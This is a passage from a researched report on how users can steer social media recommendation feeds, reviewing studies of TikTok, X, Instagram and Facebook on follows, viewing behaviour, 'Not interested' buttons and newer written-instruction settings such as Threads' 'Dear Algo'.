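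Better recommendations could explain why likes and viewing time rose, but they should also have led people to finish a larger share of the videos, and that didn't happen. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to predict whether someone will finish a short video, or that TikTok deliberately mixes in videos people will skip, because the unpredictability keeps them watching. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. People may also have become pickier, which would hide an improvement in the recommendations.

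The growth in use may not apply to everyone who tries TikTok. All the participants were still active when they donated their data, so people who disliked their feeds and left are missing. The analysis also excludes days when a person didn't open the app, so someone who went from daily half-hour sessions to one long session a week would appear to be using TikTok more. Only 26 percent of participants had 120 active days on record, although use also grew among them.

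In newer data, light users appear to increase their viewing most. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 800 American users, in which light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months while heavy users stayed at around four hours. *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) describes a chart of the same data that sorts people by how active they were at the start. Sorting them this way exaggerates the growth among light users, because some of them just had a quiet start. But some heavy users must also have had an unusually busy start, which should have made the group's viewing fall later. It didn't fall, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase among light users.

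iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports that the archive TikTok gives users leaves out their "Not interested" clicks. Researchers who study donated archives can therefore see that a topic came back, but not whether the user had rejected it.

### Do feeds become better matched or just more repetitive?

TikTok seems to do much of its basic matching of videos to users within about a day. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first 1,000 videos recorded for each of 220 people from the same group of donors. They counted a video as personalised if, for example, the person had liked or finished a video with one of the same hashtags among the previous 50.

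A little over half of the videos met the researchers' definition of personalised, but so did about 20 percent when they shuffled videos between users. Allowing for such coincidences, they estimate that TikTok personalised 30 to 50 percent of its recommendations. That share hardly changed between the 100th video and the 1,000th. The median participant watched about 90 videos a day, so 1,000 videos is only about 11 days, and the share could still grow over a longer period.

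The team also found that people with more personalised feeds liked more videos and saw more from accounts they followed. This is partly circular, because the definition of personalisation relies on likes and follows.

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) followed 100 donated viewing histories for 160 days. They used an AI model to describe each video and sorted the videos into 100 groups, such as pets or make-up tutorials. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on just five groups. About four of those five changed from one day to the next, so a feed that seems stuck on one subject in the evening could look quite different the next day. Over six months, the median person's top five groups took up only 21 percent of their viewing time.

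This doesn't rule out a persistent political topic. Some groups, such as people talking into microphones or talk show clips, reflect a video's format more than its subject. Political videos could move between these groups while politics kept the same share of the feed.

Viewing time rose, as in the earlier study. The videos people saw also had fewer and fewer likes, which Masood and colleagues interpret as a shift from popular videos to niche ones that suit each person better. But if the researchers collected the like counts after the viewing period, part of the drop could be because the videos people saw earlier had had more time to gather likes.

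### What the studies say about satisfaction

Masood and colleagues also asked people to use TikTok for ten minutes and rate the quality of the videos. People gave slightly higher ratings when the videos differed more from those in their history. A feed that matches someone's old interests more and more closely might therefore become less enjoyable. But each person gave ratings on only one occasion, and the comparison is between people, so it can't show whether anyone's satisfaction changed over the months.

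*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) comes closer to connecting heavy use with how people feel about it. The researchers surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classified 27 percent as highly likely to be addicted, and invited all of them to donate their viewing histories, which can be combined with the survey answers. But people can be addicted to a feed and still be satisfied with it, and a single survey can't show how people's feelings change.

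A better study would ask the same people every month about a random sample of the videos in their feeds and whether they regretted the time they had spent. It would also need to contact people who stopped using the app. If time spent on the app rose while satisfaction fell mainly among people who later left, studies of active users would miss the people whose feeds got worse.

### Is it the recommender, the person or the platform?

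A feed may change because the recommender has learned more about the person, the person's tastes have changed, or the platform has changed its rules or received different posts. Donated histories show the combined effect of these causes.

Researchers can detect changes in the platform or its content by comparing the feeds of new scripted accounts set up at different times, like those in the 2024 election audit by Ibrahim and colleagues. They could check whether a person's interests have changed by showing them the same videos months later and seeing whether they still want to watch them. If neither comparison finds a change but the person's feed is different, the recommender has probably updated its predictions about them, correctly or not.

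#### Meta's changing rules on politics

Meta has reduced political content since 2021, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). Meta said users had asked for less of it. Cunningham and colleagues write that one of the changes was to stop giving any extra weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts on Facebook. In early 2024, Meta also stopped proactively recommending political content.

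Meta reversed course on 7 January 2025, saying it would phase political content back in and use personal signals to decide who should get more of it. It also promised more options for controlling the amount. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as saying that many people wanted this content and that it had proved impractical to define clearly what counts as political.

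Users could have mistaken either change for an effect of the "Not interested" button. They might have thought their recent clicks had worked when political posts dropped in early 2024, or that their old clicks had expired when the posts increased in January 2025.

Either decision could have made some users' feeds better and others' worse, because some may have wanted less politics and others more. This makes it hard to say whether a rule improves feeds in general. A personalised rule could help both groups, but only if Meta can tell which users want less politics and which want more.

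#### More posts made with AI

A feed can also change because people post different things. AI tools make it easy to produce large numbers of images and videos, and a recommender can recommend these even if its ranking formula stays the same. Someone who dislikes them may have to reject similar posts from many accounts.

The evidence on how common such posts are comes mostly from search results. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports on the top 30 results for searches in Spain, Germany and Poland. About 25 percent of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, compared with about 5 percent on Instagram. More than 80 percent of this imagery looked like photographs or realistic video.

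Search results depend on the search terms, so the share of AI-generated posts in a personalised feed may be very different. The figures also don't show whether AI posts are displacing better ones, since people may want to see some AI-generated posts and spam can be made without AI.

Low-effort material was a problem before AI tools existed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis which found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. AI could make running such pages easier because the people behind them no longer need to find posts to copy. How much of this material reaches people still depends on how the feed ranks it and whether viewers respond.

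### Why older audits go out of date

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* shows how quickly findings about a feed can change. In January and February 2025, the researchers repeated parts of earlier audits, mainly one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and one by Vombatkere and colleagues. They ran scripted accounts in pairs. The two accounts in a pair usually differed in one way, such as how long they watched certain videos. Each account watched up to 250 videos in each of four sessions.

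| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following | Watching |
| Does watching a video for longer matter? | Little effect beyond 75% of its length | Strong effect at four times its length |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

TikTok may have changed its recommender in the roughly three years between the audits. The videos had certainly changed, and so had some of the methods. The team had to reconstruct missing details of the earlier studies, and one link to published code no longer worked. They also corrected a flaw in some of the earlier tests, in which accounts had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the other videos.

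The finding that watching now matters more than following is particularly uncertain, because the recommender may have ignored many of the likes and follows in the audit. After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

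The choice of measure also affected whether the data showed a strong or a modest effect of location. Accounts in different countries had very little in common under a strict comparison of hashtags. Under a looser one, their feeds were about 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent for accounts within the United States.

Despite these problems, older audits can still show what a recommender did at a particular time, and a comparison between two accounts running side by side remains valid for that period. But their exact figures will probably become outdated quickly. The two experiments on YouTube's buttons date from 2022, so more time has passed since then than it took for the TikTok findings to change. Masood and colleagues' data come from before TikTok's US business changed owners and the app introduced new terms in January 2026.

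### What platforms have found about the long run

Platforms can run much longer experiments than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from public statements, leaked documents and the workshop. In several cases, the effect of a ranking change reversed over time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
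| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |
| YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. If they had judged these changes only by early engagement, they would have made the wrong choice each time, even if their only goal was to increase long-term use. A feed could gradually get worse through a series of changes that each passed a short test. Many platforms try to catch this by keeping some users on the old version for six to twelve months.

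Ranking by engagement still seems to keep more users than showing posts in chronological order. The workshop participants reported that people with chronological feeds spent less time on their platforms and were less likely to keep using them, and that these differences lasted for months or years. On Twitter, a group that had stayed on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The long experiments suggest that platforms can keep even more users by combining engagement with measures of quality.

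Rejecting posts can help improve a feed. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, the company used clicks, such as those on a post's close button, to predict what people would dislike. When it added these predictions to the ranking, ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content fell 8 to 10 percent. One person's clicks may therefore affect other people's feeds, as on the platform X.

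Satisfaction with a whole platform is much harder to influence. In a 2018 test, a major change to Facebook's ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5 percent. Most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably in such surveys. A feed could get slightly worse several times without any single survey showing it.

Surveys about individual posts are more useful to platforms, but platforms can predict users' answers only roughly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Several platforms said such predictions were associated with better retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

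Later evidence partly supports the platforms' own results. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the ranked feed on increased engagement, but switching it off didn't significantly reduce it. The experiment lasted seven weeks, which was too short to test the more important claim that better posts bring people back over the years. To test that, independent researchers would need to keep part of a live platform's ranking unchanged for years and survey people who leave as well as those who stay.

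## How can an opaque feed be steered through follows and behaviour?

A user can steer a feed without knowing exactly how it works. Following or unfollowing accounts changes which posts the recommender considers, and its predictions about those posts change with what the user watches, skips and likes. X's published code suggests that behaviour now matters more relative to follows than it did in 2023.

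### How posts travel through the follow graph

The follow graph is the network of who follows whom on a platform. Suppose someone follows Ana, who posts about gardening. The recommender can show them Ana's posts, but it can also show them a stranger's post about an election because Ana liked it, so Ana can bring politics into the feed without writing about it. It can also show them a post that nobody they follow has seen, because people with similar tastes liked it.

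Twitter's 2023 system used all these routes. According to Twitter, posts from followed accounts made up about half of the average "For You" feed. A model called Real Graph predicted how likely two users were to interact, and the system included more of an author's posts when that score was higher. An account that someone followed but ignored therefore probably supplied fewer posts than one they often replied to.

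Twitter found posts by strangers by searching a live record of follows and reactions. It looked for posts that the people a user followed, or people with similar interests, had engaged with. These searches supplied about 15 percent of the feed. Twitter's code documentation also describes a service that could count how many of the accounts a user followed had liked posts by a particular author.

Twitter picked most other posts by strangers by comparing posts with users' interests. One of its main tools, SimClusters, sorted users into about 145,000 overlapping communities built around influential accounts. Some were groups of friends with a few thousand members, while the largest, for subjects such as news, had hundreds of millions. The more a community's members liked a post, the more strongly the system associated it with that community. Twitter updated the communities every three weeks,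 so unfollowing several political accounts may not have changed this part of the feed right away.

Following an account therefore affected much more than whether a user saw that account's posts. Twitter's published table of signals lists follows as an input to five of the six components it covers, including the one that suggested new accounts. That component also supplied posts from those accounts, so people could see an account's posts before deciding to follow it.

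### What changed on X in 2026

X's public code still listed these graph searches in September 2025. In the 2026 releases, X describes two main sources of posts. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies posts from accounts the viewer follows. Phoenix, the model that also ranks the feed, finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

Phoenix finds these posts with two neural networks. One turns the viewer's engagement history and other characteristics into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of numbers too. As in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, Phoenix calculates the match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. The posts with the highest matches become candidates. Suppose the first number stands for politics and the second for gardening, though in practice the numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The table shows how a viewer's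 matches change after they spend some time liking gardening posts and ignoring political ones.

| | Viewer's numbers | Match with a political post (0.8, 0.1) | Match with a gardening post (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| After | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

If the numbers depended only on engagement, unfollowing political accounts wouldn't change either match. Thunder would stop supplying those accounts' posts, but Phoenix could still find similar posts by strangers. In 2023, unfollowing someone could also cut off posts that had reached the user through that person's likes. The 2026 description doesn't list a separate source for such posts.

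Follows may still have some influence on what Phoenix finds. X loads the list of followed accounts along with the engagement history, and the May version also loads data on followed topics and on which users follow each other. X doesn't explain how much of this affects retrieval. Follows also have an indirect effect, because people can only like or reply to posts they see. Someone who unfollows political commentators will have fewer chances to engage with politics, which should gradually change their engagement history.

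### How much of a feed depends on whom someone follows

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, tried to separate the influence of follows from that of the ranking. They set up 20 scripted accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Ten began by following one Democratic Senate candidate each, and ten by following one Republican. Twice a day, each account then followed six more. Half chose from accounts that their existing follows had retweeted, and the other half chose from Twitter's suggestions.

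From 2 to 25 November, the researchers collected the first 50 posts from each account's ranked and chronological feeds, again twice a day. Twitter restricted two accounts, which left 18 accounts and 90,544 posts. Five accounts ended up with left-leaning networks, five with right-leaning ones and eight with neutral ones. None of the 18 accounts liked, shared or replied to anything.

The study scored the accounts in each feed from −1 (left) to +1 (right), mainly by whose posts they retweeted. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one raised the average score by 1.54. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised it by only 0.12.

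That comparison makes follows look more powerful than they would be for most people. Few users replace a left-leaning network with a right-leaning one, and the 1.54 applies to the chronological feed, where follows naturally have a strong effect. The two groups' networks had average scores of −0.65 and 0.72. If the relationship between network and feed is linear, someone following 100 accounts could move the feed's score by about 0.11 by replacing five right-leaning accounts with five left-leaning ones, which would have roughly cancelled the effect of the ranking.

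For someone who wants less politics, the amount of election content matters more than its direction. Election posts made up 14.6 percent of what the neutral accounts saw, compared with 27.7 percent for left-leaning accounts and 31.4 percent for right-leaning ones. The ranking reduced the share from 30.5 to 24.9 percent for left-leaning accounts and made no detectable difference for the others. However, it raised the share of posts by politicians from 2.9 to 5.4 percent on average.

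Follows also affected the quality of information. The researchers checked posts against a collection of 135 election rumours and a list of unreliable websites.

| Measure | Feed | Left-leaning network | Neutral network | Right-leaning network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one election rumour | Chronological | 2.5% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| | Ranked | 0.4% | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| Sessions with at least one low-quality link | Chronological | 28.8% | 43.8% | 92.5% |
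| | Ranked | 5.8% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Share of all links that were low quality | Chronological | 3.8% | 11.0% | 31.5% |
| | Ranked | 9.0% | 20.0% | 29.3% |

Ranking doubled exposure to rumours for right-leaning accounts, the only group for which the difference was statistically significant. It also seems to have improved link quality, mostly by showing far fewer links. For left-leaning accounts, links appeared in about 19 percent of chronological posts and 1 percent of ranked ones. Among the remaining links, the low-quality share rose for left-leaning and neutral accounts.

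The accounts never reacted to posts, so the recommender had little to use except their follows. Duskin and colleagues chose this design to isolate the network's effect. But a real user with years of likes and replies gives the recommender much more information, so their follows probably matter less. The study also predates the 2026 system.

More recent evidence suggests that followed accounts can make up a small part of the main feed. In the 2025 German audit by Prama and colleagues, only 20 percent of "For You" posts came from accounts the test accounts followed, compared with the 50 percent average that Twitter reported in 2023. This doesn't prove that the share has fallen for everyone, because the test accounts followed only 64 politicians and X had few followed accounts to draw on.

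In an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri writes that choosing whom to follow was once a meaningful way to shape one's experience, but "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He says YouTube made this switch in 2016 and X and Threads in 2023, while Instagram began adding recommendations to its feed in 2020. He argues that the change became inevitable once people had moved personal posts to stories and private messages, which left little from friends to fill a feed.

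Mosseri gives no figures for how much influence follows have lost. He was also promoting a new Instagram tool that lets people edit a list of their interests, so he had a reason to emphasise the weakness of follows. But he runs Instagram, so his admission is still useful. Someone who unfollows every political account there will probably still see political posts.

### What happens when people change whom they follow

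*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* provides the best evidence that unfollowing helps. It reports a survey and two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people. The researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. These users' feelings toward the opposing party improved by 23.5 percent compared with a control group, and the effects lasted at least six months.

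The participants also engaged with more accurate news and became more satisfied with their feeds, without engaging less overall. This makes unfollowing more attractive than leaving the platform, since people can remove a few accounts and keep everything else. The results also fit the idea that a ranked feed's effects last after someone turns the ranking off partly because they still follow accounts they found through it.

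A change in feelings doesn't show how much political content remained in the feeds. Someone could feel warmer toward the other party because they saw less politics, or because they saw the same amount in a calmer tone. People paid to unfollow partisan influencers might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. That is less likely to explain an effect still present six months later, but it could have influenced their answers about feelings and satisfaction.

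People seldom make such changes without an incentive. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that people rarely unfollow accounts they have chosen, including those that spread health misinformation. To test whether followers of such accounts would at least add a better source, they bought ads on X in February 2025 aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread health misinformation.

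The ads asked people to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a group of scientists who explain health research. Half the ads made a simple request. The others appealed to people's independence by inviting them to "break the bubble" and explore something new.

| Request | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | New follows |
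|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, simple | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | Unknown |
| CDC, appeal to independence | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | Unknown |
| Those Nerdy Girls, simple | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls, appeal to independence | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

The appeal to independence worked significantly better than the other ads when it promoted the CDC, but even then fewer than 2 percent of people clicked. Of the promoted accounts, only Those Nerdy Girls shared its list of followers, and it gained three from more than 14,000 showings. The paper's title says that follow networks didn't change, but nobody knows how many people followed the CDC through the ad. The number can't be higher than 178, because people had to click the ad first.

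The two sets of results are compatible. Few people added an account when a stranger's ad asked them to, but the paid experiments tested what can happen when people remove accounts, and adding one health account wouldn't have removed anything. The ads also reached people who hadn't expressed any wish to change their feeds, and who therefore lacked the motive of someone who already wants less politics.

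### What people do to train their feeds

The users Li and colleagues interviewed skipped posts they didn't want and deliberately clicked on posts they liked to get more like them. Some searched for new subjects when their feeds became repetitive.

People used "Not interested" mainly to remove inappropriate posts or make recommendations more relevant. With the button, they could tell the recommender what to avoid but not what to show instead. They used deliberate skipping, clicking and searching for a wider range of purposes, especially to make the feed more varied.

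The interviews show what people believe works, which could be wrong. A person who searches for pottery, likes a few videos and then sees more pottery can't tell which action caused the change. Experiments provide better evidence for some actions than for others. In the TikTok tests by Kaplan and colleagues, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their share of the feed compared with watching them. In several TikTok audits, scripted accounts searched for their topics but always watched the results, so the audits don't show the effect of searching alone.

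Deliberate steering can also backfire. Someone who skips videos they enjoy, hoping for more variety, gives the recommender false information about their tastes. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting this can make recommendations less accurate. They also describe a theoretical model by Haupt and colleagues in which users choose carefully what to watch during an initial phase because those choices affect what they see later. If real platforms work this way, deliberate behaviour may help most in the first sessions after someone opens an account or resets a feed.

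### A program that learns to steer TikTok

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) automated this process with a program that operates the TikTok app on an Android phone and learns which actions bring up a chosen kind of video. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries different actions and repeats those that earn the highest reward.

For each video, AutoLike turns the speech into text and combines it with the written description. Other models then give the text two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how closely the video matches the chosen topic, and the second measures how negative it is. AutoLike acts on the video, for instance by liking or skipping it, and then moves on to the next one. The reward depends on how close that next video is to the goal:

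reward = 1 − distance / √2

If the goal is negative videos about mental health, the target score is 1 for both topic and negativity. If the next video scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for negativity, its distance from the target is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45, and the reward is 0.68. A cheerful cat video with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 would get a reward of 0.15.

AutoLike keeps an estimate, Q, of how useful each action is for each kind of video. After an action, it updates the estimate with

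new Q = Q + α(reward + γ × best next Q − Q)

where α sets how quickly it learns and γ how much it values later rewards. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, an estimate of 0.40 followed by a reward of 0.68 would rise to about 0.43. AutoLike usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random in case that works better.

In eight experiments, Le and colleagues showed that AutoLike could steer TikTok toward selected topics and moods. In one comparison, AutoLike received twice as much negative mental-health content as a control run. This is good evidence that behaviour can steer a feed without any knowledge of the recommender's internal workings. But the doubling could be from 2 to 4 percent of the feed or from 20 to 40 percent, which would affect a user very differently.

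The program also had advantages over people. It scored every video and had a single goal, whereas people get bored, watch some videos by accident, and watch for many reasons. Still, someone who often pauses on upsetting videos could produce a similar result without meaning to.

AutoLike steered the feed toward content, so its results don't show how well people can steer a feed away from something. The most direct way to use this approach to reduce political content is to steer the feed toward another subject. Le and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use AutoLike to test whether skipping is enough to avoid harmful content.

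### A procedure for someone who wants less politics

The table lists one-time changes first, then ongoing habits. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but experiments support some of its parts.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfollow accounts that bring in politics | Yes, for satisfaction and feelings toward the other party on Twitter; the effect on the amount of politics is untested |
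| 2. Block or mute persistent accounts | Partial, from related tools on YouTube and X |
| 3. Stop watching and answering political posts | Yes, for skipping other topics on TikTok, though many topics returned when accounts watched them again |
| 4. Watch and like a replacement subject | Yes, with scripted accounts on YouTube and TikTok |
| 5. Count political posts in a fixed sample every week | None, because this step measures the result |

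The first step matters most on platforms that show many posts from followed accounts. TikTok users see few videos from accounts they follow, so they could go straight to the later steps. On X, it makes sense to start with accounts that post about politics many times a day, and also to check those that mostly repost other people's political posts.

Blocking and muting are useful against accounts that keep appearing even though the user doesn't follow them, because X's filters remove all posts from blocked and muted accounts. Muting also works for a friend the user would rather not unfollow. Muting words is more practical when hundreds of accounts post about the same subject.

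Two experiments indirectly support this step, though neither tested X's own block button. One is Mozilla's test of YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button. The other, *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026), used an app to hide political leaders' posts on X from randomly chosen users, who became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less low-credibility content.

The third step includes not arguing with posts. X's algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest", according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), so scrolling past a post quickly is safer than replying angrily. Where a "Not interested" button is easy to reach, clicking it should work better than skipping the post, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' tests.

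For the fourth step, the replacement should be something the person enjoys, because they will have to keep watching it. It also helps if many people post about it, as they do about cooking, which largely displaced US politics in Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit. Watching moderate channels similarly displaced far-right recommendations in the YouTube bot study. A less popular subject may take longer to fill the feed, or never fill as much of it.

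The weekly check should start before any of the other steps, to provide a baseline. A user could count the political posts among the first 50 in their feed at the same time every Sunday, using the same definition of "political" each time. They should scroll at a steady pace and not open anything, because the check itself gives the recommender new signals.

Small samples vary a lot by chance, so a drop from 15 political posts out of 50 one week to 10 the next may mean nothing. The count would have to fall to about 7 for the difference to reach the usual 95 percent confidence level. Four weeks of checks give 200 posts, and a fall from 60 to 42 between two such periods would be enough. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because posts in one session often concern the same news event.

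Counting posts from followed accounts and strangers separately helps a user choose what to change. If most of the political posts come from followed accounts, unfollowing can remove more of them. If most come from strangers, skipping them and engaging with another subject is more likely to help.

A rarely used second account can show whether politics has become more common across the platform. During an election campaign, political posts may increase in both feeds even if the steps are working, so the difference between the two feeds is more informative than the number of political posts in either one.

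## Do written instructions and outside re-ranking give more durable control?

Since late 2025, several platforms have let people describe what they want to see instead of rejecting posts one at a time. A written request for fewer political arguments is much clearer than rejecting one clip, but it may not last any longer. Facebook combines such requests with what it has learned from a person's behaviour, and requests on Threads expire after a few days. Outside tools can keep applying an instruction, but only while they are running.

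### What people can now ask for

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short-video feed, in December 2025. The setting lists the interests Instagram has inferred for a person and lets them ask for more or less of a subject, according to AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). People can also delete incorrect interests, Instagram's vice president of product says in Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025). Instagram extended the setting to its Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed, Social Media Today reports.

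The list lets the person in the opening case check whether Instagram has identified politics as one of their interests, which they couldn't do before. But the list is an AI-written summary of their activity. The ranking model doesn't need a category called politics to rank political clips highly, so deleting the word from the list may not undo everything the model has learned.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with a setting of the same name for its main feed and Reels. People can add topics or write what they want in their own words. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone clicks "Interested" or "Not interested". This could fix one of the button's main weaknesses, which is that it doesn't record why someone clicked. Someone who rejects a clip of shouting politicians could explain that they dislike the shouting but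 don't mind politics. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, interpret the text, and Meta says recommendations change within the same session.

On Threads, people can write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and reposting someone else's request applies it to their own feed too, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). They can also view active requests and remove them early, according to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*. A newer Threads setting, "Your Algo", lets people choose a duration of one, three or seven days.

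| Setting | What a person can express | How long it lasts | How it combines with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics to see more or less of | The person can edit the list | Instagram first fills the list from past activity |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Topics, or requests in their own words | Meta gives no duration | Facebook weighs requests along with its existing signals |
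| Threads, "Dear Algo" | A request in their own words, posted publicly | Three days | It temporarily adjusts the personalised feed |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | A written request | One, three or seven days | It temporarily adjusts the personalised feed |
| TikTok, topic settings | More or less of a listed topic | It survives a feed refresh | Some posts on the topic still appear |
| TikTok, keyword filters | Words to avoid | They survive a feed refresh | They block matching posts whatever the person has watched |

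A Dear Algo request lasts three days, which suits the uses Threads suggests, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding spoilers for a TV show. But someone who is tired of politics in general would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year. The request is also a public post, so it could reveal something personal. Someone trying to stop gambling, for example, may not want everyone they know to see them ask for fewer betting posts.

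There is little evidence of how well these settings work. Meta's description of the Facebook setting includes no measurements. According to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who added "snowboarding" to the Instagram version soon got a Reel with that label, but it showed skiing. That suggests the setting can act quickly and mislabel videos, but one person's trial isn't enough to tell how large the effect is or how long it lasts. The audits of "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok didn't test written requests, so their results may not apply here.

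### How an instruction can fail without expiring

Whether an instruction lasts depends partly on how the recommender applies it. Suppose a feed shows only posts that score at least 0.25, and a political post scores 0.30. A user asks for less politics but watches several political clips over the next week, which raises the score of similar posts to 0.38. The table compares three ways a platform could carry out the request.

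| What the recommender does | Just after the request | After the person watches political clips |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.10 from the score of each political post | 0.20, so the post doesn't appear | 0.28, so the post appears again |
| Allows at most 5 political posts in every 50 | No more than 5 | No more than 5 |
| Removes every post it classifies as political | None, apart from mistakes | None, apart from mistakes |

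With the subtraction, politics comes back even though the request is as strong as it was on the first day. To the user, the setting would seem to have expired. With a cap or a filter, the user's viewing can't bring back more politics, although posts the recommender fails to recognise as political can still get through.

Meta hasn't explained which method it uses on Facebook. It says it combines written text with everything it already understands about a person's tastes, which sounds more like the subtraction than a cap. But Meta also offers a stricter control. According to *User Control*, Meta's list of settings for its platforms, the recommender takes "Not interested" into account, while another option hides posts that contain chosen words or emojis.

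### When someone asks for less politics and then watches it

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that deliberate instructions should have more authority than traces of past behaviour. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness, even though the person never wanted it to be a lasting part of what they see.

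Likewise, if people have asked for less politics, that request is better evidence of what they want than their finishing another political video. And if a few minutes of viewing can cancel the request, it is least reliable for people who find politics hard to resist, as with betting videos.

There is also a good case for letting behaviour override the setting. Someone might ask for less politics in the week before an election, forget about the setting, and become interested months later in a law that affects their job. They would notice unwanted posts but might never notice what the setting was hiding, and they could search for the law only if they had heard of it. A request can also be vague. "Less politics" could include local school closures or climate research, which the person may not have meant.

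When Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by readers' stated preferences, the feeds became calmer but more one-sided. Someone who wrote "less political anger" could end up seeing mostly their own side's politics if the recommender inferred that they objected mainly to anger from the other side.

Trattner treats three requests differently: to see a topic less often, to pause it for a month, and to exclude it until further notice. He would let a "show less" preference adapt to later behaviour, as long as the platform makes that clear. A pause should last its full term unless the person deliberately ends it. This seems sensible, because someone who chooses a month has already said how long the request should outweigh their behaviour, while someone who asks for "less" has specified neither an amount nor a duration.

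He also wants people to be able to choose what a request applies to. Someone who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to follow a local newspaper and find its disaster coverage through search. If the setting also removed the newspaper's posts, the person might switch it off.

If someone has requested less politics but watches six political clips in an evening, the app could also ask whether they want to keep the request. Asking after every clip would be annoying, but an occasional question could let the app tell a change of mind from a lapse.

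### Feeds built from a person's own words

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people choose among feeds, including ones made by other users and developers. Someone who dislikes the ranking in one feed can switch to another and keep their account and the people they follow. They don't have to build a feed themselves, but they depend on whoever maintains the one they choose.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for making such feeds from written instructions. A person first describes the feed's general purpose and selects its sources. They then write prompts for what should and shouldn't appear, and choose what the ranking should prioritise. They can revise any of this later. Since the feed follows these choices, pausing on a political post shouldn't by itself bring in more politics.

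The team tested Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users in a two-phase study over several weeks. Participants used it to find new material and filter out irrelevant or toxic posts, but making a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study shows that people can build feeds this way, but it was too small and too short to show whether most would keep using them.

Other research gives reason to doubt it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite earlier findings that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. They add that building a feed from scratch gives up the benefits of a recommender that has learned from many people's behaviour. People can't easily describe a video that would pleasantly surprise them, even if they can list the subjects they like.

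### Compass: a tool that keeps repeating the request

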